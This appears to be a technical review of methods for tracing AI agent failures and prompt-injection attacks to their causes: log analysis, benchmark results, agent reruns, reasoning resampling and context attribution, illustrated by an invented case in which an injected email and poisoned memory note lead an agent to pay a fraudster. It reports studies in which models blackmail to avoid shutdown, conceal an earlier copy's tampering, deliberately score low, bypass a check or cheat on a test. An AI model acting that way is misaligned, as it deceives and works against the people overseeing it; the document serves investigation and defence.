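Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks, 300 from each of two collections, mixed into five months of ordinary logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The ordinary logs contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls, none involving an injection. AgentTracer found the exact injection point in 94.17% of the attacks. Of the tool calls in its reconstructed attack chains, 93.56% belonged to the attack (the path precision), and the chains included about 90% of all the attack's tool calls.

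AgentTracer found the injection point in 94% of a separate set of 100 attacks. The best competing method, AgentArmor, found it in 76%, and Codex, a general-purpose agent that investigated the logs, found it in 70%. AgentArmor recovered slightly more of the attack calls than AgentTracer, but nearly half of what it reported was unrelated to the attack. Some of the competing methods had no complete public code, so Yao and colleagues rebuilt them from their published descriptions, which makes the exact margins less certain.

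They also tested what each component contributes. When they linked the tool calls chronologically, without using the agent's reasoning, accuracy on the injection point fell from 91% to 74%. When they asked a language model directly whether each call departed from the request, without a structured list of permitted steps, accuracy fell to 64%. Replacing the first-stage cut with a language model that searched the complete history had less effect on accuracy, which was still 89%, but the analysis took 31% longer.

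The main tests don't cover mistakes an agent makes without an attacker, which investigators will often face. Every log to be traced contained a successful injection, so the results don't measure how often AgentTracer would wrongly trace the agent's own mistake to a harmless web page. Yao and colleagues also tested AgentTracer on 100 clean logs, but they checked only individual links in the graph and didn't attempt a full trace. AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate links, or 3.5%. It also flagged 25 links where the agent had departed from the user's request with no attacker involved. If an agent does this after reading a web page, AgentTracer could plausibly trace the mistake back to that page.

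AgentTracer also assumes that nobody has altered the log, but the falsified entries in the Hugging Face investigation show that this can happen. It needs the agent's reasoning records, which some model providers withhold, and it assumes those records reflect reasonably well why the agent acted. It covers only injections that led to tool calls, not those that only made the agent give its user bad advice.

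The memory note is also hard to trace because it came from an earlier run. Yao and colleagues say AgentTracer could follow a stored note back to the run that wrote it, and in a trial on 45 such attacks it found the injection point more than 85% of the time. They left the trial out of their main results because the sample was too small. In the invented case, this method would work only if the earlier run's log still existed.

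### Language models as log readers

A simpler approach is to give the log to a language model and ask which step went wrong. This covers every kind of failure, including those with no attacker. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025 that became the standard test, contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps, and hand-built systems produced the other 58, which average about 52 steps. For each run, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

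Early results were poor. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when given the whole log at once, named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built runs but the right step in only 6.9%. Finding the agent is much easier because these runs have about six agents on average, and a model that picks the wrong step may still pick one by the right agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports another test, in which GPT-4o found the right step in 17.2% of the 58 hand-built runs. Always choosing the last step was correct in 12.1%, or three fewer runs.

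Newer methods reorganise the log before identifying the faulty step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of which others, then look for suspicious steps and trace their effects. In the paper's example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent compares two rankings and overlooks the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answers that five films appear on both lists, when the correct answer is six. The wrong number first appears at step 19, but comparing the table with the second agent's use of it places the error at step 16, where experts also placed it.

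Changing only the layout of a log can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without adding any information. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% on the automatically assembled runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 started at 46.4% on the raw log and gained only about two points from the grouping. It reached 55.2% when it could explore a graph of the run and look up the original log entries as needed.

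On the 58 hand-built runs, however, the same system found the right step in only 17 (29.3%). Real agent logs are often even longer. Luo and colleagues tested their own method and eight earlier ones on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Their method was the best at finding the exact step, but it did so in only 23.6% of runs. Counting answers within five steps either way as correct raised this to only 36.2%.

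A stronger model doesn't automatically fix this. On Who&When, CoLFA scored 46.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash, a small Chinese model, and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. This may be partly because the experts' answers are open to dispute.

### Where the correct answers come from

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to review 289 failed runs independently and mark every step that had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. If one expert thinks the agents should have searched the web first and another thinks it was fine to start by writing code, they will disagree about where the run went wrong.

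A benchmark that accepts only one correct step per run gives no credit for other reasonable answers. In and colleagues conclude that this flaw, not the models, was largely responsible for the poor results on Who&When. That conclusion is probably too strong, because they scored models on how closely their ranking of suspicious steps matched the experts' ranking. This test is more forgiving, and a model can agree with experts without finding the cause.

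Experts agree more often when they have to choose a single decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes the benchmark TraceElephant, whose three annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step before discussing their answers. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91, on a similar scale, for conversational tasks averaging 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding tasks averaging 120. Longer logs seem to make agreement harder, although the type of task also differed.

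Causing a failure deliberately lets researchers identify the responsible step by experiment rather than opinion. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, produced 12,326 failed runs this way. It replayed successful runs up to a certain step, introduced an error there and let the agents continue. It kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains.

Scores on runs with injected errors are far higher, but they don't carry over to natural failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program to pick out the faulty step from its wording. The program found 90.9% of the injected errors in *Who&When Pro*. When trained and tested the same way on TraceElephant, whose failures arose naturally, it found 27.1%.

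Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that such programs may be relying on superficial cues in the agent's reasoning text. They built a classifier that looks at one step at a time and so can't check a step against the rest of the run. On two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, it found 95% and 100% of the errors from the wording of the agent's reasoning. In one of those systems, the process that injected the errors had also left every later step without reasoning text, so picking the last step with reasoning text was right 99.7% of the time. Language models trained on this data scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points.

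The table lists the main results, but the studies tested under different conditions. For example, Luo and colleagues gave the reader the correct answer to each Who&When task, and Bakish and colleagues did not.

| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built | GPT-4o reading the whole log (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*) | 59.8% | 6.9% |
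| Who&When, hand-built | Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, all | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, all | Luo and colleagues | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant | Duan and colleagues | not reported | 27.1% |
| *Who&When Pro*, 300 runs with injected errors | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% (of 89 runs) | 80.3% |

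The rows on natural failures are the relevant ones for an investigator. A reader that is right about half the time on short logs and about a quarter of the time on long ones can suggest where to look first, but its answer shouldn't go into a report as a finding.

### The first mistake and the cause

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't be enough to trace a harmful action to its cause, because a run can contain many mistakes that didn't matter. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a set of 148 agent runs in which human annotators marked 841 errors, nearly six per run. Agents repair some of their errors later, and others never affect the result.

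A step in a failed run is decisive if correcting it would have saved the run, which is a but-for test. But most log readers apply this test only by reading the log. Deng and colleagues, for instance, ask a language model to judge whether a correction would have turned failure into success, without making the correction and rerunning the agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned this way can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They had two AI coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored an agent to an intermediate state and let it continue, and the other found three.

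Statistics over many incidents can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through the responses of online services. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

Comparing the failed run with successful ones is a quick way to check for this kind of error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study in which verification failures were also common in successful runs. In the invented case, the company could search its old logs for other payments where the agent wrote "confirmed" without having checked anything. If that happened in hundreds of payments that reached the right account, the unfounded "confirmed" is a persistent weakness in the agent and can't by itself explain why this payment went to a fraudster.

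A cause also doesn't have to be a mistake. Reading the supplier's email at step 6 was part of the agent's job, so someone searching the log for the first error would pass over it and probably stop at step 14. They would also miss whatever went wrong when the agent saved the memory note, because that happened in a different run, which this log doesn't cover.

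## Rerunning the agent from a chosen point

An investigator can't tell from the log in the invented case whether the agent would have paid without the note and the email. To find out, they can use resampling, which means restarting the agent many times from a chosen step, with and without those texts, and comparing how often it pays.

A single rerun shows very little about how a step affected the outcome. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that fixed a bug after reading a test file, but failed in a rerun where it opened the documentation instead. According to the paper, one such pair doesn't establish what reading the test file contributed, because both continuations involved chance.

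### The procedure

1. Choose the step to restart from, and keep everything before it as the log has it.
2. Rebuild the exact text the model received at that step, and return files, databases and mailboxes to the state they were in.
3. Decide whether the agent's tool calls will reach live systems, recorded outputs or a simulation.
4. Run the same model forward many times with the same settings.
5. Classify each result by a rule written down in advance.
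6. Edit the context, run the agent again in the same way, and compare the rates.

Keeping the earlier steps fixed matters because a rerun of the whole task may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to a search agent. It deletes one of ten documents from a search result and restarts the agent at that step, with every earlier step unchanged. Shah's software allows other edits. It can redraw the agent's decision, force a particular action, replace a tool's output or swap in another model.

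Live tools are rarely an option, because an agent restarted before step 17 with a working payment tool could send the fraudster another €48,000. Recorded outputs are safe, but none exists for a call that the original run didn't contain. They may also stop making sense after an edit. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then feeds in the user's later messages unchanged, although a real user might have answered the new reply differently.

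That leaves simulation, using either a test copy of the real system or a language model that makes up plausible outputs. The simulated outputs can determine the result. Suppose that in some reruns the agent emails the supplier to ask about the new account. Whether it then pays depends on whether the simulated supplier confirms the change. It would be safer to stop the rerun when the agent sends the email and count that as a separate outcome. *CausalFlow* (2026) executes corrected steps where it can, as in coding tasks, but for web browsing it goes further than simulation and asks a language model to judge whether the corrected run would have succeeded. That judgment is a prediction and shouldn't count as a rerun.

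A simple rule can detect a payment to a given account number. Vaguer outcomes, such as deception, usually require a language model as judge, which adds its own errors.

The reruns with the unedited context are the control, and they have to go through the same procedure as the others. Canale and Soulis (2026) used such a control in *ReplayRCA* because an agent may recover by luck on a second try. They had models propose a single corrected action for each of 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop, then restarted the agent five times from that action. They also restarted it five times from its original action and subtracted that success rate. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over this control, and 5 of the 62 runs could not be repaired by any model. Forcing one strong model to correct only the last step lowered its result by 17.1 points, which suggests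 that the last step was often too late. Even a successful repair shows only where someone could have saved the run, which may not be where the trouble started.

### Deciding which explanations to test

An investigator could edit almost anything in a long context, and testing each edit takes many reruns. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, follows a two-step protocol. Investigators read the agent's chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then change the prompt or environment to test them. The chain of thought may not be faithful, but it can still suggest explanations worth testing. The researchers practised on six environments in which agents did something worrying for unclear reasons. Because nobody knew the true reasons, the researchers relied on agreement between independent experiments.

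Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that* describes four environments in detail. In one, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors for money. It finds a legal file showing that the company's main client uses its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the agent added these concerns to the email. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with harmless text, this never happened, so the material was the trigger. They then made narrower edits to find out which aspects of the material mattered.

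| Model and behaviour | Edit | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 discloses the surveillance to investors | Remove the ethical content | 65% | 35% |
| The same | Remove several possible reasons together | 65% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek R1 conceals that an earlier copy of itself made a test too easy | Say that a developer did it instead | 46.9% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately scores low on a maths test | Make clear that the user doesn't want a low score | 60.5% | 4.2% |

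The last row shows why these tests are worth running. The model's chain of thought was full of confusion about what the user wanted, and clearing up the confusion removed most of the low-scoring behaviour. That behaviour had looked like self-preservation because the documentation for the test the model was taking said that a model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" and would not be deployed.

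Testing one factor at a time can hide a real cause. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered Kimi's disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After Aditya and Gerson removed several other reasons to disclose, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reduces this problem by varying 12 features of its test environments independently and estimating the effect of each from many combinations.

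A good hypothesis also makes predictions that an investigator can check. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post on the same research, describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to fix many errors before saving its work. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check. If the model was avoiding the work, it should do this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. The researchers also looked for signs that the model was hiding the shortcut and found none. They put little weight on that, because the model might have misunderstood the test or suspected it was being tested.

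In the invented case, if the agent took the agreement between the note and the email as confirmation, it should also pay a different new account when both texts give it, and hesitate when the texts disagree. Investigators may be able to automate some of this work. Anthropic's CHIVE system finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts and investigates it by editing the prompt, and it has run thousands of these investigations.

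### The invented case in numbers

The investigator restarts the accounts agent in a test copy of the company's systems. Steps 2 to 5 concern only the invoice and contain nothing from the memory note, so the investigator can safely keep them. All the figures are invented.

| Context | Restarted at | Payments to the false account | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Step 7 | 60 of 100 | 50–69% |
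| Note and email removed, all later steps regenerated | Step 7 | 4 of 100 | 2–10% |
| Note and email removed, steps 7–16 kept | Step 17 | 52 of 100 | 42–62% |

The third row needs its own control, in which the agent is restarted at step 17 with its context intact. For simplicity, we assume that this also leads to payment in 60 of 100 reruns, although the two controls would probably differ in a real case.

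The 95% intervals account for chance variation among the reruns. About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. They use Wilson's formula, which still works when the rate is close to zero. The table below shows how the interval narrows with more reruns if 60% of them end in payment.

| Reruns | Payments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31–83% |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% |
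| 400 | 240 | 55–65% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many reruns, so the number needed depends on the size of the effect. Removing both texts and regenerating the later steps lowers the rate by 56 points, with an interval of about 45 to 65, so 100 reruns of each context are plenty. When steps 7–16 are kept instead of regenerated, the drop is 8 points, with an interval of about −6 to 21, which includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point difference, the investigator would need about 600 reruns of each context.

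#### Why the restart point matters so much

By step 17 the agent no longer needed the fraudster's texts, because its reasoning at step 14 had repeated the account number and described the change as confirmed. The investigator left that reasoning in place for the step 17 reruns, so someone who saw only those reruns might wrongly conclude that the texts hardly mattered.

Restarting at step 7 measures the total effect of the texts, including the effect of anything they led the agent to write, while restarting at step 17 measures only their direct effect, given what the agent had already written. An investigator who wants to know whether the texts led to the payment needs the total effect, which requires regenerating every step that could have drawn on the texts.

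The four remaining payments happened because the agent searched the mailbox for payment details and found the fraudster's email again. The investigator had deleted the email from the context but not from the test copy of the mailbox. Pakhomov and Nijkamp similarly distinguish editing what the agent sees from changing the state of the world. Changing only one can create a situation that could never have occurred.

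Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found the same persistence in a real experiment, reported in *Thought Branches*. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, and selected 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning, and had the model finish from there 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence contained an obvious error that the model would notice and correct.

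An agent may also be less critical of its own words than of text from other sources. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that presented identical false claims either as a model's own reasoning or as messages from users, tools or memory. Models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were attributed to another source. This would help explain why "confirmed" at step 14 could do so much damage.

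Restarting very early can also mislead investigators. Shah notes that redrawing an early, irrelevant step redraws every later decision, including the one that mattered, so the early step can appear to have an effect. Comparing intact and edited contexts from the same restart point avoids that mistake. To find where the action became likely, an investigator can restart the unedited agent halfway through the run and check how often it takes the action, then search the earlier half if the rate is already high or the later half if it isn't. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests this for very long runs.

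### Resampling a single reasoning step

The same method works inside the chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used it to study which sentences in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just after it, and 100 times from just before it so that the model wrote a replacement.

Often the new sentence meant nearly the same as the old one, and such a rerun shows little about whether the old one mattered. They therefore kept only the reruns in which a similarity score showed a clearly different meaning. The importance of a sentence S is then

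importance(S) = D(answers with a different sentence in place of S ‖ answers with S)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. If an agent makes a payment in 60% of reruns with a given sentence and in 20% of reruns with a different one, the sentence's importance is about 0.33. If the second figure is 56%, the importance is about 0.003.

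Bogdan and colleagues tested a fairly small version of DeepSeek R1 on ten hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, mattered more than sentences that carried out a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, had ranked the calculations highest. The calculations change what the model would answer at that moment, but an earlier plan may already have made them inevitable. If agents work the same way, "confirmed" may only be the result of an earlier remark about how to check the new account, and that remark may be the most important sentence before the payment.

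#### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove the idea, because whatever prompted it is still in the context. If an investigator deletes "confirmed" at step 14, the agent may write it at step 15. Macar and colleagues count how many times they must resample before an idea stops reappearing, and call this number its resilience. They also calculate importance using only reruns in which the idea never reappears.

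Macar and colleagues applied this to a well-known test in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning often mentions their own survival. The researchers took 20 blackmail runs from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four resampling attempts and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The simpler measure, which ignores whether a removed idea comes back, showed little difference between the types of sentence.

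This is evidence against self-preservation as the motive, but it isn't conclusive. As Macar and colleagues acknowledge, a model could act on a goal without writing it down. Selection is also a problem, because reruns in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. An agent that never writes "confirmed" may have noticed something suspicious about the email, which could be why it doesn't pay.

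Aditya and Gerson applied repeated resampling to the case of DeepSeek R1 and the easy test. When they kept removing sentences about the earlier copy of the model, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Changing the note itself reduced it much further, to 7.4%, so the sentences seem to account for only part of the note's effect.

#### Hand-written edits

An investigator might prefer to write a replacement sentence by hand, such as "I have not verified this account." Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced at the same point. In the blackmail test and a similar one on whistleblowing, sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other runs had almost no effect on the final action. Sentences the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

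Hand-written sentences often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. In the blackmail test, the model changed its immediate plan after 64.7% of insertions of hand-written sentences and 67.4% of insertions of sentences it had generated itself, so the two kinds differed mainly in their effect later in the run. If a hand-written correction at step 14 doesn't stop the payment, the investigator can't conclude that step 14 was unimportant.

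All these reruns take a lot of compute. A typical solution in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, so 100 reruns at each one add up to over 14,000, and an agent's reruns also involve tools. For most incidents, it makes sense to resample whole steps first, then single sentences only around the step where the rate changes.

### Why identical settings give different outputs

Even with the same model, context, temperature and seed, two reruns may differ because they may add the same numbers in a different order, and computers round the result of each addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one comes next, and everything after it may change too.

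Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of calculations varies from one run to the next. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of the variation to batching, citing work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. The output then depends on how busy the server was, which customers' logs don't record. Providers could prevent this with special software, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports can produce identical outputs regardless of batching, though with a trade-off. Shah got exact replays from a model on a local machine that handled one request at a time.

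*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift between identical runs. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8, so close decisions are the most affected. This matters little for an estimate based on hundreds of reruns, since random sampling already causes much larger differences, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to repeat the original run exactly.

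#### Differences in the surroundings

The agent's surroundings can also differ between runs. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded actions from 71 failed runs in a simulated world of apps, without any model. With the documented settings, only 42 runs reproduced the original printed outputs, database changes and final verdict. Resetting the random number generator before each action raised this to 68.

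Most of the mismatches were trivial. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the first check, the text about when a login expired had changed, and at least 24 of those still ended with the same database. But a live agent might react to the changed text. In another case, two replays matched on every check, but the same password-reset request then stored different data in each because their random number generators were in different positions.

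Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that runs restored from the same saved state can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. They restored saved states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies agreed because they all started from the same wrong position in the random sequence. Investigators should therefore compare a restored run with the original. Canale and Soulis do this by replaying every recorded action and checking that each output matches exactly before they change anything.

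### Updates, suspicion and rare actions

A provider may change a model or the software around it while the reruns are in progress. If the investigator does all the reruns with the intact context on Monday and all those with the edited context on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like an effect of the edit. Alternating between the two contexts, and repeating some of the first reruns at the end, would reduce this risk.

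Agents may also notice that a rerun isn't real. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the funding email looked like a test, though in fewer than 10% of runs. It behaved nearly the same in those runs as in the others, but Aditya and Gerson still excluded them from their main analysis. Checking what a model writes can't detect suspicions it doesn't write down, and other models may be more suspicious. It is also hard to guess which way suspicion would bias the results. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work on Gemini models that recognised a test for bad behaviour and then deliberately behaved badly. Rerunning a real incident has an advantage over an invented test, because the context is genuine up to the restart point and only the later tool outputs can look fake.

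Rare actions are difficult to reproduce because they require many reruns. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 1,000 runs, 100 reruns have less than a 10% chance of producing it, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. Restarting closer to the action helps, since the rate there may be much higher, but it leaves out the earlier steps that made the action possible. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes a way to find rare behaviour that a training update introduced. The method compares the model before and after the update and exaggerates the difference each time it picks a token, so that a one-in-a-million behaviour can appear in far fewer reruns. This finds examples of the behaviour but can't measure its true rate, because the exaggerated model is not the one that caused the harm.

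### From many reruns to the original run

A payment rate of 60% describes how the agent tends to act from step 7, not what happened in the original run. The measured rates do, however, narrow down what could have happened in that run.

Imagine again that each run with the note and email has a twin with the same random draws but without those texts. Of 100 runs, 60 end in payment, but only 4 of the twins do. So at most 4 of the 60 paying runs would have ended in payment without the texts, which means the two texts together were necessary in at least 56 of them, or 93%. Using the less favourable end of each interval lowers this to about 80%, which is still strong evidence. The reruns from step 17 give much weaker evidence. With payment rates of 60% and 52%, the chance that the texts were still necessary at that point could be anywhere from 13% to 80%.

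The choice of restart point also affects this answer. In another of Aditya and Gerson's environments, an agent has to guess a secret number but can cheat by reading the file that contains it. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs started from the beginning. When they took the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those 6 and let the model continue from there, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs, even though the paragraph only described the rules and the available tools. Both rates are correct, so an investigator should report the restart point along with the rate.

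In the invented case, even a figure of 93% applies only to the note and the email together. To learn how much each contributed, the investigator has to remove them one at a time.

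## Removing parts of the context and measuring the effect

The reruns of the accounts agent tested a suspicion based on the log, where the false account number appeared in the note and the email. Investigators often have no such lead, and a long run may contain hundreds of emails, tool outputs and reasoning steps, any of which could have affected the action. They can then search by ablation, removing each part of the context in turn and ranking the parts by their effect.

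### Leave-one-out scores

Rerunning an agent 100 times for each of several hundred parts would be very expensive, so most methods skip the reruns. The investigator gives the model the context followed by the action it actually took, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that action. Then the investigator removes one part and repeats the calculation. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, define the leave-one-out score of a part X as

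score(X) = L(action | whole context) − L(action | context without X)

L is the log-probability of the recorded action, averaged over its tokens. A high score means the action becomes less likely when X is missing. Scoring each part takes one pass through the model and doesn't require running any tools.

However, a high score doesn't mean that the outcome would have changed. The score is logarithmic, so it depends on the ratio between the probabilities with and without the passage. If removing a passage cuts the probability of a one-token action from 90% to 45%, the score is 0.69. A cut from 0.02% to 0.01% also scores 0.69, although the action was very unlikely even with the passage.

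Averaging over tokens causes a different problem because it can hide a large effect on one token. Suppose a payment call has 40 tokens, and removing one text cuts the probability of the token that begins the account number from 90% to 0.9%, leaving the rest unchanged. The score is about 0.12. Another text might affect only the agent's general phrasing, so that removing it lowers every token's probability from 90% to 80%. Its score is also about 0.12. An investigator who wants to know what led the agent to that account number should score only the tokens of the account number.

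Computing the score also leaves the agent's later steps in place, so in the invented case it measures only the email's direct effect, as the reruns from step 17 do.

### Two copies of the same number

To measure the total effect of each text, the investigator goes back to step 7 and has the agent regenerate all later steps. The figures are again invented.

| Texts in the context | Payments to the false account | Change |
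|---|---|---|
| Note and email | 60 of 100 | – |
| Note only (email removed) | 55 of 100 | −5 points |
| Email only (note removed) | 57 of 100 | −3 points |
| Neither | 4 of 100 | −56 points |

Removing either text alone reduces the payments only slightly, and the 95% interval for each drop includes zero. An investigator who stopped there might report that neither text had any measurable effect. Removing both texts eliminates almost all of the payments. Either text was enough to cause them, so removing only one had little effect.

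In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same malicious instruction five times in long documents, then used leave-one-out to identify the five passages most responsible for the model's false answer. Only about one in five of the identified passages contained the instruction, because removing one copy made little difference while the other four remained.

Removing parts together would address this, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A run with 40 parts has 780 pairs, and testing each pair with 100 reruns would take 78,000 reruns. Instead, the investigator can search the log for the account number and remove every text that contains it as one part. That wouldn't work if two texts pushed the agent in the same direction in different words.

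#### Dividing the effect between the texts

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the two texts. The investigator adds them to the context in every possible order, notes how much each one raises the payment rate when it arrives, and averages over the orders:

email = ½ (57 − 4) + ½ (60 − 55) = 29 points

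note = ½ (55 − 4) + ½ (60 − 57) = 27 points

The first bracket is the text's effect when it is added first, and the second is its effect when it is added after the other text. The two shares add up to 56 points, the total effect of removing both texts. The 2-point difference between the shares is well within chance variation, so it is no reason to attribute more of the effect to the email than to the note.

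The calculation gives every order equal weight, which is a convention about fairness that no rerun can confirm or refute. In the actual run the note came first, and in that order the note gets 51 points and the email 5.

The shares also depend on what else the investigator counts as a player. If the fraudster had sent the same email twice, and any one of the three texts had been enough, the note's share would fall to about a third of the total even though the note had not changed.

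A worse limitation is that very different situations can give the same shares. Suppose the agent had needed both texts to pay, and so paid in 60 runs with both but in only 4 with either one alone or with neither. Each text would then get 28 points, almost exactly as before. But a filter that caught the email would have prevented nearly all the payments in this situation and very few in the original one. A report that gives Shapley values should therefore also give the four rates.

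### ContextCite

With more than a handful of parts, nobody can test every combination, so researchers estimate the effects from a sample. ContextCite, published in 2024, was an early method for language models. As Wang and colleagues describe it, ContextCite works as follows:

1. Divide the context into parts, and keep or drop each one at random.
2. Record how probable the original output is, given the parts that remain.
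3. Repeat this many times (64 by default) with different random choices.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability by adding up a weight for each part that is present.

Each part's weight is its estimated contribution. The fitting method, Lasso, pushes small weights to zero on the assumption that only a few parts matter. This lets a few dozen trials cover hundreds of parts.

A linear model can't represent two texts that each make the other unnecessary. In the invented case, an ordinary linear fit to the four payment rates, without the Lasso penalty, gives weights of 29 for the email and 27 for the note, the same as their Shapley values. But it predicts payment in 72% of runs with both texts and 16% with neither, while the true rates are 60% and 4%. The ranking is reasonable, but using the model to predict what a filter would have achieved would give the wrong answer.

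### TracLLM

TracLLM finds the most influential passages in a context by repeatedly scoring groups of passages and splitting the highest-scoring groups in half. To find the top five passages out of 200, it first makes eight groups of 25 and scores each group as a whole. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in two, scores the ten halves and again keeps five. After about six rounds, each remaining group is a single passage.

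TracLLM scores each group of passages in three ways: by how probable the output is with that group alone, by how much that probability changes when only that group is removed (leave-one-out), and by an estimated Shapley value. The Shapley estimate adds the groups in 20 random orders and averages only the largest 20% of each group's effects. Wang and colleagues leave out the smaller effects because a passage may matter only when another is already present, and a full average would dilute that effect. TracLLM then keeps the highest of the three scores. The resulting scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they are useful for ranking the groups but don't measure each group's share of the effect.

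The main test used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on four data-centre graphics processors. The table gives results for documents of about 11,000 words with five copies of a malicious instruction. Each method had to name five 100-word passages.

| Method | Named passages that contained planted text | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 seconds |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 68% | 456 seconds |
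| ContextCite, 500 random removals | 72% | 411 seconds |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 95% | 1,876 seconds |
| Each passage on its own | 94% | 4 seconds |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 seconds |

The simplest method, which gives the model one passage at a time and checks how probable the output is, did as well as TracLLM with about a hundredth of the computation, because each copy of the instruction was enough by itself. In another test, Wang and colleagues planted one text giving the favourite phrase of someone called Bob and another telling the model to answer with that phrase, so the model needed both. Testing passages on their own found only 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. It seems sensible to run the simple method first and use TracLLM if nothing turns up.

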